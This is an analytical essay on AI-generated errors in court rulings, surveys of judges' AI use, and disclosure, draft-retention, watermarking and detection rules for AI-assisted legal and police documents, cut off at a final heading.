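Some judges' staff now use models to help write court decisions. A false statement can do more damage in a decision than in a filing, because a decision binds the parties unless a court changes it, and lawyers in later cases can cite it as law. Nobody has the job of checking a decision, either. The opposing lawyer looks for weaknesses in a filing before the judge rules, but a decision usually takes effect immediately, and the losing side has the strongest reason to check its citations.

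Judges also answer for their mistakes differently, since Rule 11 covers the people who sign filings but not the judges who rule on them. When two federal judges withdrew faulty rulings in July 2025, the law professor Christina Frohock said nobody could compel them to explain what had happened, according to Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*. The judges gave explanations three months later, after a senator asked for them.

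### Two rulings withdrawn in 2025

On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss investors' lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. Three weeks later the company's lawyers wrote to him about errors in his opinion. Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, listed them in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed to the defendants two quotations that their lawyers could not find in the cited sources, including a claim that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also contained false quotations from earlier decisions and stated that judges had let certain lawsuits go ahead when they had dismissed them.

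Neals (2025) explained that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. An early draft then went onto the docket, the court's public list of documents in the case, without the usual review. Neals had always told staff not to use generative AI for research or drafting, but only orally. He has since put the ban in writing and strengthened the review of drafts. In his new opinion of 19 August, he again refused to dismiss the lawsuit.

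The second judge, Henry Wingate, sits in Mississippi. On 20 July 2025 he issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order, that blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case and two officials whom nobody had sued (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). It also quoted phrases that are not in the law, such as "critical race theory", and cited sworn statements from four people who do not appear in the record. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later.

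Wingate (2025) gave an explanation much like Neals's. A law clerk, a lawyer who assists a judge, had used the AI search tool Perplexity to compile public information from the docket, and someone had posted an early draft by mistake. A second clerk must now review every draft, and staff must print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it.

Wingate's printing rule is probably the more useful safeguard, because nobody can print a case that does not exist, no matter who added it to the draft. Neals's ban depends on people obeying it, and his intern had already ignored both the oral ban and the law school's policy. David Kemp, who teaches AI tools at Rutgers Law School, called banning interns from using AI a "knee-jerk reaction" in Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, and would rather teach students when not to use it. But printing cases would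 not have exposed the invented plaintiffs and witnesses in Mississippi. To find those, the second clerk has to compare the draft with the docket.

Both judges said that the faulty draft had not gone through the usual review, which may explain the first order in Mississippi but not the second. Wingate replaced the order on 23 July, after the state had warned him, and the replacement still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist. Either the usual review missed the invented case or his staff skipped the review again. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same month.

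### The appeal in Mississippi

Wingate later granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked parts of the law while the lawsuit continued. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that when Mississippi appealed, one of the appeal judges asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations had not influenced the decision. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Judge Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" in the opinion, and the court ordered that a different judge take over the case.

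The fabrications Smith listed came from the two versions of the restraining order, while the injunction was a separate, later decision. Smith gave other grounds besides the AI errors, finding that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent and suggesting that he had bent the law to suit a policy agenda. One of the other two judges joined the whole opinion. The other, Judge Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which cancels the injunction and reassigns the case.

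Mississippi can again enforce the law while the case continues. The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it sanctioned no one. The teachers, students and parents who had won the injunction therefore lost the most, although a member of the judge's staff had introduced the errors. A court that finds an invented case in a filing can fine the lawyer and ignore the citation, but it has no equally narrow remedy for such an error in a decision.

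The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* advises litigants to check any decision against them for hallucinations, because checking costs less than an appeal. The Mississippi case suggests that winning parties should check too, since they have the most to lose if the other side finds an error first.

### Removing a flawed order or leaving it visible

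Neals and Wingate both took their original rulings off the docket, saying that people, especially those without lawyers, might otherwise cite them. The clerks of both courts keep copies under retention rules, but the public cannot open them from the docket.

Grassley had asked both judges to restore the originals, and his argument is the stronger one. Wingate's first order was in force for three days and Neals's opinion stood for more than three weeks, so anyone who wants to know what each court ruled in that time needs the original text. Readers also need it to judge how serious the correction was. Wingate's court called the errors "clerical", which he later said meant a failure to confirm information, not a flaw in the core legal reasoning. A reader who can see the 11 extra plaintiffs and four unknown witnesses may find that description too mild.

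In both cases, the public can still read the original because the losing side had filed a copy as an exhibit. The Fifth Circuit wrote that it was "lucky" Mississippi's lawyers had done so.

Readers can learn little from the replacements about what changed. Wingate's corrected order carries the original date of 20 July. He pointed out that a docket entry records the replacement and that no policy required him to mark the order itself. But someone who receives only the PDF sees neither the entry nor the true date. Neals's new opinion has a footnote stating that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", so Grassley was wrong to complain that it did not mention the withdrawn opinion at all. However, the footnote does not mention the false quotations or ChatGPT.

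A better practice would be to keep the original on the docket with "withdrawn" printed on every page, give the replacement its real date, and attach a list of the corrections. The mark has to be on the pages because people and databases copy documents without the surrounding docket entries. Marking the original would also protect self-represented litigants better than removing it, since removal does not recall the copies that others have already made.

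### Shahid v. Esaam

In the New Jersey and Mississippi cases, the judges' own staff introduced the errors. Errors can also come from a party, because in many American state courts the judge asks the winning lawyer to draft the order and then signs it, sometimes with few changes.

This appears to have happened in a Georgia divorce case described in *Shahid v. Esaam*, an opinion of the state's Court of Appeals (Watkins, 2025). The husband told the court that he could not find his wife, who had moved to Texas, and notified her of the divorce by publishing a notice. After learning of the divorce, she asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not searched for her properly. The court refused, in an order that cited two non-existent cases. The order named the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, as the person who prepared it, and she had cited the same two cases in her response to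 the wife's request.

When the judge signed the decision, the two cases from one side's argument became the court's stated reasons for letting a divorce stand, although the woman said she had not known about the proceedings.

Appeal courts in Georgia presume that a trial court followed the law, and this presumption is especially hard to overcome without a transcript of the hearing, which nobody supplied in this case. The wife overcame it by showing that two cases cited in the order did not exist. The judges held that they could not meaningfully review an order with such a defect and sent the case back for a new hearing. If her lawyers had not looked up the citations, she could have lost the appeal because of the missing transcript.

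Lynch's brief on appeal did not respond to the point about the fake cases. Of its 15 case citations, 11 were invented or irrelevant, and Lynch used one of the invented cases to support a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees. The court fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could impose. It said it could only speculate about whether AI had written the brief, and it made no finding on how the fake cases got into the order. The use of a model is likely but unproven.

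### A land dispute in India

In August 2025 a junior civil judge in Vijayawada, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, cited four precedents in a ruling on objections to an official survey of a disputed property. According to the German broadcaster DW, an AI tool had generated all four. The case reached India's Supreme Court in 2026.

The defendants challenged the order in the state's High Court. SCC Online's *AI-generated fake precedents* recounts that the High Court accepted that the precedents appeared to be fake and warned against using such material. But it then considered the dispute itself and upheld the order in January 2026. On 27 February the Supreme Court took a much harsher view. In a passage quoted by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, it declared that a decision based on fake judgments "is not an error in decision-making" but would amount to misconduct. It appointed a senior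 lawyer to help it examine the consequences.

The High Court's approach avoids a second round of hearings, and it can be fair to the parties when the appeal judges have everything they need to decide the question themselves. It would not have worked in *Shahid*, because how hard the husband had looked for his wife was a question of fact and the appeal judges had no transcript of the evidence. Whether to discipline the judge who cited the fakes is a separate question that need not determine who owns the land.

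Calling every such ruling misconduct gives judges who expect punishment less reason to admit that a model was involved. The details in the American letters came from judges who were willing to give them. The Supreme Court's position is easier to defend when a judge did not look up any of four precedents than when a judge missed a single citation in a party's draft.

### How an error spreads from a decision

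A false statement in a court decision can reach later cases. Legal databases copy the text and turn its citations into links. Research tools that search those databases may then retrieve the passage for a lawyer working on a similar point. A lawyer who checks the passage will find that it comes from a real decision, and may not look up the cases it cites.

There is firm evidence for the early steps. In *Shahid*, two fake cases passed from a filing into an order. In Mississippi, an invented case remained in a corrected replacement order for more than a year. Databases have also loaded and linked an invented judgment, as in the UNC Law Library's example.

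Evidence for the last step, in which a later court follows the false statement as law, is much weaker. None of the four cases above involved it. The losing side found the errors in all four, and did so early in Mississippi and New Jersey. Errors that nobody has a reason to contest, such as a misquotation in a passage that did not affect the result, could last much longer. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) gave the Senate no count of withdrawn rulings and said it did not systematically track how judges were dealing with suspected AI use in filings.

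The name *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk* now also appears in a genuine Fifth Circuit opinion, so a program that checks only whether a case's name appears in court documents could mistake the case for a real one.

### How many judges use these tools

The best figures on American judges' use of AI come from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025 they emailed a survey to 502 randomly selected federal judges, and 112 replied. Of the respondents, 62% had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, but only 22% did so daily or weekly.

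The low response rate makes the true share uncertain. The 62% corresponds to 69 judges. If none of the 390 judges who did not reply used AI, the share among all 502 would be

69 / 502 ≈ 14%

and if all of them did, it would be

(69 + 390) / 502 ≈ 91%

Neither extreme is likely, but the true figure could easily be well above or below 62%. Judges interested in AI may have been more willing to answer, but the survey went out less than two months after the Neals and Wingate letters became public, which may have discouraged some judges who use AI from replying.

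The judges used AI more for legal research (30%) and document review (15.5%) than for any other purpose, including drafting. The shares were higher for the staff in their chambers, at 40% for research and 17% for document review. They favoured products made for lawyers, such as Westlaw's, over general chatbots. Using AI for research can still put false statements into a decision, as it did in New Jersey, where the intern had used ChatGPT to find law.

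A report from the National Center for State Courts described judges who use generative AI to summarise long filings, draft text, plan training events and write speeches. All of the participants used the technology, but Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* explains that the center had selected them as early adopters. The report therefore shows what judges do with these tools, but it can't be used to estimate how many use them.

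### Policies for judges and their staff

On 31 July 2025, eight days after Neals and Wingate withdrew their rulings, the Administrative Office sent all federal judges and court staff interim guidance written by a task force of judges and officials. The guidance advises against handing core judicial work, such as deciding cases, to AI. It advises users to take extreme care with new legal questions and to independently verify everything a model produces. Under the guidance, whoever approves the use of AI remains accountable for the result. It also advises courts to consider defining which tasks staff may use AI for.

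The guidance consists of recommendations, which the Administrative Office described as temporary while the task force works on permanent policies. It recommends only that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom.

In practice, each judge sets the rules. In the December survey, about a third of judges allowed or encouraged AI in their chambers, 20% formally banned it, 18% discouraged it without a ban, and 24% had no official policy. A clerk who moves between judges in the same building may go from being encouraged to use AI to being banned from using it. Nearly half of the judges said court administrators had not offered them training, but three in four of those offered it attended.

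Rule 10.430 of California's court rules took effect in September 2025 and gave every court that allows generative AI until mid-December to adopt a policy. Each policy must forbid staff to enter confidential information into public tools and require them to take reasonable steps to verify model output. The rule covers everything court staff do, but it covers judges only in work other than deciding cases. When judges decide cases, a separate standard gives them similar but optional advice. This protects judicial independence but leaves the riskiest use under the weaker rule. A duty to verify citations would not tell a judge how to decide a case, so California could have made at least that part binding.

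### Asking a model what a word means

Some judges have openly consulted models for a different purpose, to help decide what an ordinary reader would understand by a word in a contract or statute. American courts often face this question. They have traditionally used dictionaries and their own sense of the language, and more recently searchable collections of text.

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a child was hurt on a trampoline that an Alabama landscaper had installed at ground level. The landscaper's insurance covered "landscaping", and the parties disagreed about whether this job counted. Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and both answered that it could. The court decided for the insurer on another ground, so the models' answers had no effect on the case. Newsom described the experiment in a concurrence,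 a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result.

Newsom argued that models learn from an enormous amount of everyday writing, the kind of language that ordinary meaning depends on. He said they can take account of context and, unlike a survey of hundreds of people, are cheap and available to everyone. He also argued that a judge who prints the question and the answer is more open than one who picks a convenient dictionary without explaining why. He acknowledged that models hallucinate and may underrepresent people who write little online, and that lawyers could shop for a favourable answer. He proposed using models alongside the older methods.

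Newsom returned to the idea later that year in *United States v. Deleon*, a robbery case. The defendant had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him, and his sentence depended partly on whether this had "physically restrained" the victim. Newsom asked three models for the phrase's ordinary meaning ten times each. The 30 answers varied in wording and length but gave the same basic meaning, and he took the small variations as a sign that the models reflect how real people speak.

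### When the answer depends on the question

Repeating one question shows how much a model's answers vary from run to run, but not how much they would change with a different question. Suppose a model scores from 0 to 100 how well a word fits a set of facts. The score varies between reasonable wordings of the question with a standard deviation of τ, and between runs of the same wording with a standard deviation of σ. If a judge tries W wordings, n times each, the average has a standard error of

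√(τ²/W + σ²/(Wn))

If τ is 20 points and σ is 10, thirty runs of a single wording give a standard error of about 20 points, barely better than one run. Thirty different wordings, run once each, give a standard error of about 4. Both methods take the judge the same effort, but the judge learns much less from the first, even though its answers look more consistent.

Experiments suggest that the wording of a question can change how some models interpret legal texts. Jonathan Choi (2025), in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, found that models' judgments about legal texts depended heavily on how he phrased the prompt, how he extracted the answer and which model he used. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not Ready for the Bench*, asked models whether insurance terms covered particular events and found that changing the format of the question could reverse the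 conclusion. The models' answers also matched people's judgments only weakly to moderately. Newer models may be more consistent, but consistency alone would not make them agree with ordinary readers.

Choi's results also weaken the argument from everyday language. The training that developers add later to make a chatbot helpful and careful can move its answers away from common usage. A current model also mostly reflects recent writing, which makes it harder to use for interpreting old statutes. And a model trained after May 2024 may have learned from *Snell*, so a judge who asks it about trampolines and landscaping could get an answer based on Newsom's opinion.

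Dictionaries have some of these faults, since editors choose which senses to list and judges can pick the dictionary that supports the result they want. But every reader of the same page sees the same words, and both parties can argue about them years later. They can do the same with a model's answer only if the judge keeps a record of the experiment.

A judge who consults a model about meaning should put in the record the exact wording of every question, the name and version of each model, the date, any settings, and all the answers, including those from trial runs. Newsom attached the models' answers to his opinions, which is more than most users do. The judge should also choose the wordings before seeing any results and include at least one that each party considers fair. Above all, the parties should see the questions and answers before the decision, while they can still object. In *Matter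 of Weber*, the judge printed Copilot's answers in his ruling, after he had decided how much they mattered.

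## Disclosing AI use and keeping the drafts

Judge Newsom attached the models' answers to his opinions, so anyone who disagreed with him could see what he had asked and how the models responded. Most official documents drafted with a model give readers far less information. Lawmakers and courts have started to require more disclosure, usually a notice on the document, data embedded in the text or file, or a log that the agency keeps. A notice alone may not help a reader judge a particular sentence.

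### What each kind of disclosure can tell a reader

| Requirement | Question it answers | What happens when someone pastes a paragraph elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Visible notice | Did anyone use a model on this document? | The notice stays behind unless the person copies it too |
| Data in the file's properties | Which program produced the file, and when? | Ordinary copying leaves it behind |
| Watermark in the choice of words | Did a particular company's model write this passage? | It moves with the words, but editing weakens it and short extracts hide it |
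| Audit trail | Who used the tool, on what material, and what did it produce? | It stays with the agency, and the reader needs a reference to find it |

In the housing case, the second official would have learned from a notice that a model had helped with the inspection report, but not that the tenant only "thinks" the leak began after the roof work. A log with the inspector's notes and the model's draft would have shown the tenant's uncertainty, but he would have needed a reason to ask for it. A notice is therefore most useful when it refers to a log.

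Some marks of AI use survive by accident. OpenAI's marker remained in the American report on children's health because it was part of the web addresses in the references.

### California's law on police reports

California's SB 524 requires both a notice and an audit trail. The governor signed it on 10 October 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. Under the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 524* reproduces, police agencies have four main duties when an officer produces a report wholly or partly with AI:

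- **Notice:** the report must name every AI program used and prominently state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." This can go on each page or in the body of the text.
- **Signature:** the officer who prepared the report must sign to confirm that they reviewed it and that the facts in it are true and correct.
- **First draft:** the agency must keep the first draft that the AI produced for as long as it keeps the official report.
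- **Log:** for the same period, the agency must keep a record of who used the AI and which video or audio footage went into the report.

The notice is the same whether a model wrote the whole report or one paragraph of it. A reader who wants to know more has to compare the report with the draft, and that comparison shows only what the officer changed. If the model transcribed a name wrongly and the officer missed it, the mistake appears in both versions. A defence lawyer needs the recording to find it, so the log's reference to the footage matters as much as the draft.

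SB 524 also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement. Without that provision, if the model's draft described a suspect's jacket as red and the officer corrected it to blue, a defence lawyer might accuse the officer of changing their story. The lawyer could probably still use the draft to ask how carefully the officer had checked it, since the provision establishes only that the draft isn't the officer's statement.

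The law leaves some gaps. It requires agencies to keep only the first draft, defined as the initial text produced solely by AI. If an officer generates four drafts and edits the fourth, the kept draft could have little to do with the report. The law's definition of AI covers tools that draft from camera recordings or enhance an officer's dictated report, but it may not cover an ordinary chatbot into which an officer types notes. The law also sets no penalty for an agency that ignores it.

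A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill lists the police chiefs' association and the Peace Officers Research Association of California as opponents, and Oakland Privacy and Los Angeles County's supervisors as supporters.

### Utah's narrower duties

Utah was the first to legislate, with the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 7 May 2025. It requires police reports with AI-generated content to include a disclaimer saying so and the author's certification that they have read and reviewed the report for accuracy. It does not require the report to name the tool, or the agency to keep a draft or a log.

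Utah's law covers more records than California's. It applies to any "law enforcement record" created partly with generative AI, regardless of the tool's input, so a report generated from notes typed into a chatbot would count. But it requires less of the officer's certification. A Utah officer certifies that they reviewed the report for accuracy, which can be true even if they missed an error, while a California officer confirms that the facts are correct.

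A bill to extend the Utah law failed in 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made agencies publish their AI policies and list each tool's safeguard settings, including whether officers could switch them off. The state Senate passed it 28–0, but the House struck its enacting clause on 6 March (FastDemocracy, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2026). The settings matter because a department can own software with several safeguards without using any of them.

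### Draft One's missing drafts

SB 524's requirement to keep drafts was a problem for Axon, whose Draft One software erased them. In a July 2025 investigation based on police records, software settings and Axon's manuals, EFF found no way to tell afterward which parts of a report came from the software and which from the officer. An Axon product manager had said in a roundtable discussion that the software erased drafts "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

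The logs recorded little except that an officer had requested a draft and signed an acknowledgement. Departments depended on the disclosure notice to find their AI-assisted reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, which required a notice, searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it could not produce a list of its AI-assisted reports. When a Colorado department had the same problem, Axon exported the information from its internal records.

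In a statement to Ars Technica for *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon defended not keeping drafts by saying it had designed Draft One to mirror the existing process, in which agencies save only the final, approved report. Another Axon representative compared the software to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report.

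The comparison works for an officer's own revisions, which all come from one person's memory. With Draft One, a company's software writes the first draft, and the officer may be reading some of its sentences for the first time. If a false statement is in the final report, it matters a great deal whether the officer wrote it or overlooked it. EFF points out that an officer caught in a contradiction on the witness stand could blame the AI, and this would be hard to disprove without the draft.

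### What Axon changed

Axon has since added a way to keep the drafts. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in March, describes a feature planned for December 2025 that stores the original text before the officer edits it. The guide also describes a department-wide report on officers' use of Draft One, which EFF had not found in the earlier manuals.

The storage feature is available only in the United States, and it is off by default so that agencies can update their policies first. A California department that left it off would have to save its drafts some other way to comply with the law. Another setting deletes a draft when the agency deletes the footage it came from. Using this setting could also break California law if the agency keeps the report longer than the footage, and Axon advises agencies that must keep reports longer not to use it.

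Axon also does not store one of the draft's sources, the extra details an officer can speak or type before Draft One writes anything. The guide compares these to "an informal memo for your eyes only". The software works them into the narrative, but the log shows only whether the officer gave any. If the draft mentions a knife that nobody on the recording talks about, the stored draft does not show whether the officer added it or the model invented it. Keeping these details would solve this at almost no cost.

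Some log entries reveal more than EFF's account of the earlier version suggests. They include the type of incident, the seriousness of the charge and whether the officer made an arrest. By default, Draft One does not draft reports on felonies or arrests, although departments can allow both. A supervisor can see from the log whether an officer was refused a draft, changed the entries and tried again.

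An agency can also insert a standard notice at the top or bottom of each draft, but officers can delete it before they submit the report. The log would still show that they had used the software, though a prosecutor who receives only the report would not know to ask for the log.

According to the guide, when an agency creates a new user role in Axon's evidence system, people in that role can by default read transcripts and use Draft One, but they cannot play the recordings until an administrator allows it. An officer in that role could therefore draft and sign a report without being able to check it against the recordings.

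### Two hearings in Arizona

In November 2026, a court near Phoenix considered the case of a man whom a state trooper had arrested for drunk driving. The trooper reported that the man was driving at 100 miles per hour, smelled of alcohol and showed six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. The report ended with a note that the trooper had used software called Truleo AI and that the content reflected the trooper's own observations. Daniel Fenzel, who heard the case, could not tell from this note whether AI had written the factual allegations. He was "unable to determine probable cause at this time" and released the man, although the prosecution could continue (ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026)).

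A lawyer for the state police said that troopers must check each draft against the body-camera footage and that a supervisor must review it. If the trooper had checked the draft this way and said so in the report, Fenzel could have taken that into account. The note that the content reflected the officer's observations gave no supporting detail.

In the second case, from the nearby town of Gilbert, the officer had used Draft One to report a domestic disturbance. Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, aggravated assault. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) groups this with the first ruling, but the order it quotes gives a different reason: the narrative did not establish that the alleged victim feared immediate injury. Fenzel found probable cause for two lesser charges but gave the report limited weight because it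 did not explain how much the AI had contributed. The Gilbert order is milder than the drunk-driving one, and neither binds other courts.

Local prosecutors responded by circulating a model notice in which the officer states that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for tasks such as grammar and organisation, and that all the facts came from the officer's own investigation. This is useful information if the officer wrote the account and used software to tidy it, but it would often be misleading for Draft One, which selects the parts of a transcript to include and writes the sentences about them. If every officer pastes in the same paragraph, the courts will again be unable to tell these two uses apart.

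Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse police narratives written with AI help. But they depend on officers to admit using it, because even experienced supervisors could not recognise such reports.

### Prompts and drafts as public records

No law like SB 524 covers most official documents, so general public-records rules determine what an agency keeps. For American federal agencies, the National Archives' test depends partly on whether an employee saved the model's reply, which gives the employee a lot of discretion. Someone who copies three paragraphs from a chat window into a report and closes the window has used the reply, but may have saved only those paragraphs.

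Drafts take up too little storage to justify deleting them. Axon's standard drafts are 300 to 500 words long, so three thousand of them, about as many as Palm Beach County found, would contain at most 1.5 million words, or roughly ten megabytes of plain text. The more serious objections to keeping them concern disclosure. Drafts can contain names that an agency later has to seal, and lawyers can demand any record an agency keeps. When a Draft One user redacts part of a narrative to seal it, Axon's system deletes the whole original draft unless the agency has saved a copy.

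Keeping a draft does not make it public. EFF notes that California exempts police narratives from public disclosure altogether. A defendant may be able to get the draft in their own case, but a researcher who wants to measure how often officers correct the software would need a department's cooperation.

For the housing report, a sensible minimum would be to keep the inspector's notes, the prompt, the draft she worked from and the signed version. Anyone could then see that the model dropped "thinks" and that she did not restore it. The draft and the signed version alone would not show this, because the word is missing from both.

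### Court orders on disclosure

Courts began requiring parties to disclose AI use in filings after the first fabricated citations appeared. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper from the body that advises on civil justice in England and Wales, gives several examples. In the federal court for northern Texas, a party that prepares a brief with generative AI must disclose this on the first page, and the judge can order the party to identify which parts were prepared that way. Since May 2025, Magistrate Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania has required anyone who files a paper in his cases, with or without a lawyer, to disclose the use of AI, identify the passages, say which tool they used and how, and certify that they checked every citation.

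Singapore takes a lighter approach. Its courts do not ask for a statement in advance, but may ask a person who used AI to declare that they followed the court's guidance on accuracy.

New South Wales has different rules for argument and evidence. Lawyers may use AI in written submissions if they verify, in the document itself, that the authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant. An affidavit or witness statement must state that AI was not used to generate its content. A party can ask for permission to use AI for an attachment to a witness statement, but only in exceptional cases and after giving details of the planned use.

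### Why some courts prefer a duty of accuracy

The Civil Justice Council's paper proposed no new rule for statements of case, the documents in which each side sets out its claim or defence. The Council considered it enough for a named lawyer to take professional responsibility for the document. Guidance for English judges similarly states that a lawyer who uses AI responsibly generally has no reason to mention it, although this depends on the context.

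One reason is that lawyers already have to answer for what they file, however they drafted it. Another is that "use of AI" is hard to define, since it can mean checking spelling, transcribing a meeting, searching for cases or writing the argument. As these functions become part of ordinary legal software, a lawyer may not know whether a notice is due. The Council also worried that notices would prompt further questions to the court and cause delay. And if almost every brief carries a notice, the notices will no longer help judges decide which briefs to check.

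These points are convincing for legal argument, because a judge can test an argument without knowing who thought of it. They are much weaker for a witness statement, whose value depends on its being the witness's own recollection, which a judge cannot look up. A model might turn "I think he was angry" into "he was visibly agitated", and the witness might sign it in good faith. A duty of accuracy does not address this problem, because every fact could be roughly right and the judge would still be assessing confident wording that came from the software.

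The Council made the same distinction, proposing a declaration where AI had generated evidence that the court is asked to rely on, but not for administrative uses such as transcription and spell-checking. In its final report in October 2026, it recommended that the use of AI in witness statements and expert reports be declared to the court, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). The Council wants a new practice direction, a set of instructions that supplements the court rules, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (2026). These recommendations do not yet bind anyone.

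It is harder to decide whether people without lawyers should have to disclose AI use. They owe no professional duties, so a judge has less reason to trust what they file, and a notice could be a useful warning. But requiring one could also discourage them from using what may be their only source of help, and many would overlook the requirement. The consultation paper left them outside its scope, but the final recommendations did address them, according to *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026).

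### The European rule and its exception for reviewed text

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems to mark generated text in a form that software can detect, unless the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input. The article also requires organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it.

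The second duty has a wide exception. Disclosure is not required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Most official documents have a named author and an approval process, so their publishers could usually claim the exception. A consultancy in Deloitte's position could point to its internal review, even though that review missed a reference to a book that did not exist. The most important question about the exception is therefore how thorough the review has to be. The duty would not cover unpublished documents, such as a police briefing to a safety group.

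The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving suppliers of systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks. It also began work on a voluntary code of practice for marking and labelling AI-generated material.

### How a text watermark works

The most promising way to mark text so that the mark survives copying is to put it in the choice of words. In a common design, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half before it picks each word, with a different division each time. It then leans towards green words. The result reads normally, but someone with the key can count the green words. A person who doesn't know the key will choose green words about half the time. If a text has T words, of which G are green, the detector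 calculates

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance.

Suppose that a model picks green words 70% of the time. A 400-word police narrative would have about 280 of them, where chance would give 200, so z is 8 and a coincidence is practically impossible. If the officer rewrites half the words, the expected count falls to 240 and z to 4, which is still strong evidence. But a 12-word sentence from the housing report, "The leak in flat 4 began after the roof work in March," would have only about eight green words. A person would produce at least that many by chance about 19% of the time, so the single sentence that another official quotes is too short to carry a usable mark.

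Official prose also leaves less room for a watermark, because the software can't vary its wording when it copies a name, a statute or a witness's exact words. Watermarking works only if the supplier adds the watermark and lets others test for it. Someone can remove most of the watermark by rewriting the text with a second model that doesn't add one.

A watermark can also mislead about authorship. If a witness writes a statement and asks a model to correct the English, the corrected version may test positive for a watermark even though every fact came from the witness.

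### Detectors without a watermark

Without a watermark, a detector can only estimate from style whether a model wrote a text. In an example with invented numbers, a court bans AI from witness statements and runs a detector on all 2,000 it receives in a year. Witnesses or lawyers used a model for 80 of them and edited the results, and the detector catches 48 of these (60%). The other 1,920 were written without AI, 300 of them by people writing in a second language. The detector wrongly flags 12% of those 300 (36) and 1.4% of the remaining 1,620 (about 23).

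The court then has 107 flagged statements, and 59 of them (55%) are honest. It has also missed 32 statements that broke the rule. Second-language writers produce about 16% of the honest statements but receive 61% of the false accusations.

The unequal error rates in the example have some basis in research. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few such mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren, probably because they treated simple, predictable wording as a sign of AI writing. Newer detectors may be fairer, but a court that uses one on writing by asylum seekers or migrant workers should first test it on writing by people like them.

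A flag can still justify a judge asking how the witness prepared the statement, or asking for an earlier version. The flag should not be enough for a penalty, particularly as an honest witness has no easy way to prove that they wrote something themselves.

### What an AI label does to readers

Disclosure rules assume that readers will use the information well, but experiments on other kinds of text give this assumption mixed support. In a 2024 study, Altay and Gilardi showed news headlines to almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a model had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling the headline false. The AI labels did not make readers better at picking out false headlines.

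In 2025, Gallegos and colleagues tested whether labelling an argument as AI-written makes it less persuasive. They gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments for policies, which were either labelled as the work of an AI, labelled as the work of a human expert, or left unlabelled. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the arguments changed people's views by about the same amount in each group.

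Neither experiment measured whether people checked a source, which is the behavior a disclosure rule most depends on. Prosecutors also read differently from people glancing at headlines. But Fenzel's first ruling resembles the general discount, because he could not tell which allegations to doubt and so declined to rely on any. An officer who sees an honest notice lead to a suspect's release has a reason to omit the next notice.

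Labels can also affect how people read documents that lack one. Suppose that officers use a model for a share m of reports and add the required notice to a share c of those. Among the reports without a notice, the share written with a model is

m(1 − c) / (1 − mc)

If officers use a model for half their reports and label 80% of those, one in six unlabelled reports involved a model. If they label only half of the model-assisted reports, one in three did. A reader who takes a missing label as proof that a person wrote the report would often be wrong. An agency can find out how often only by comparing its reports with the software's log.

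## Whether models should mark how reliable their statements are

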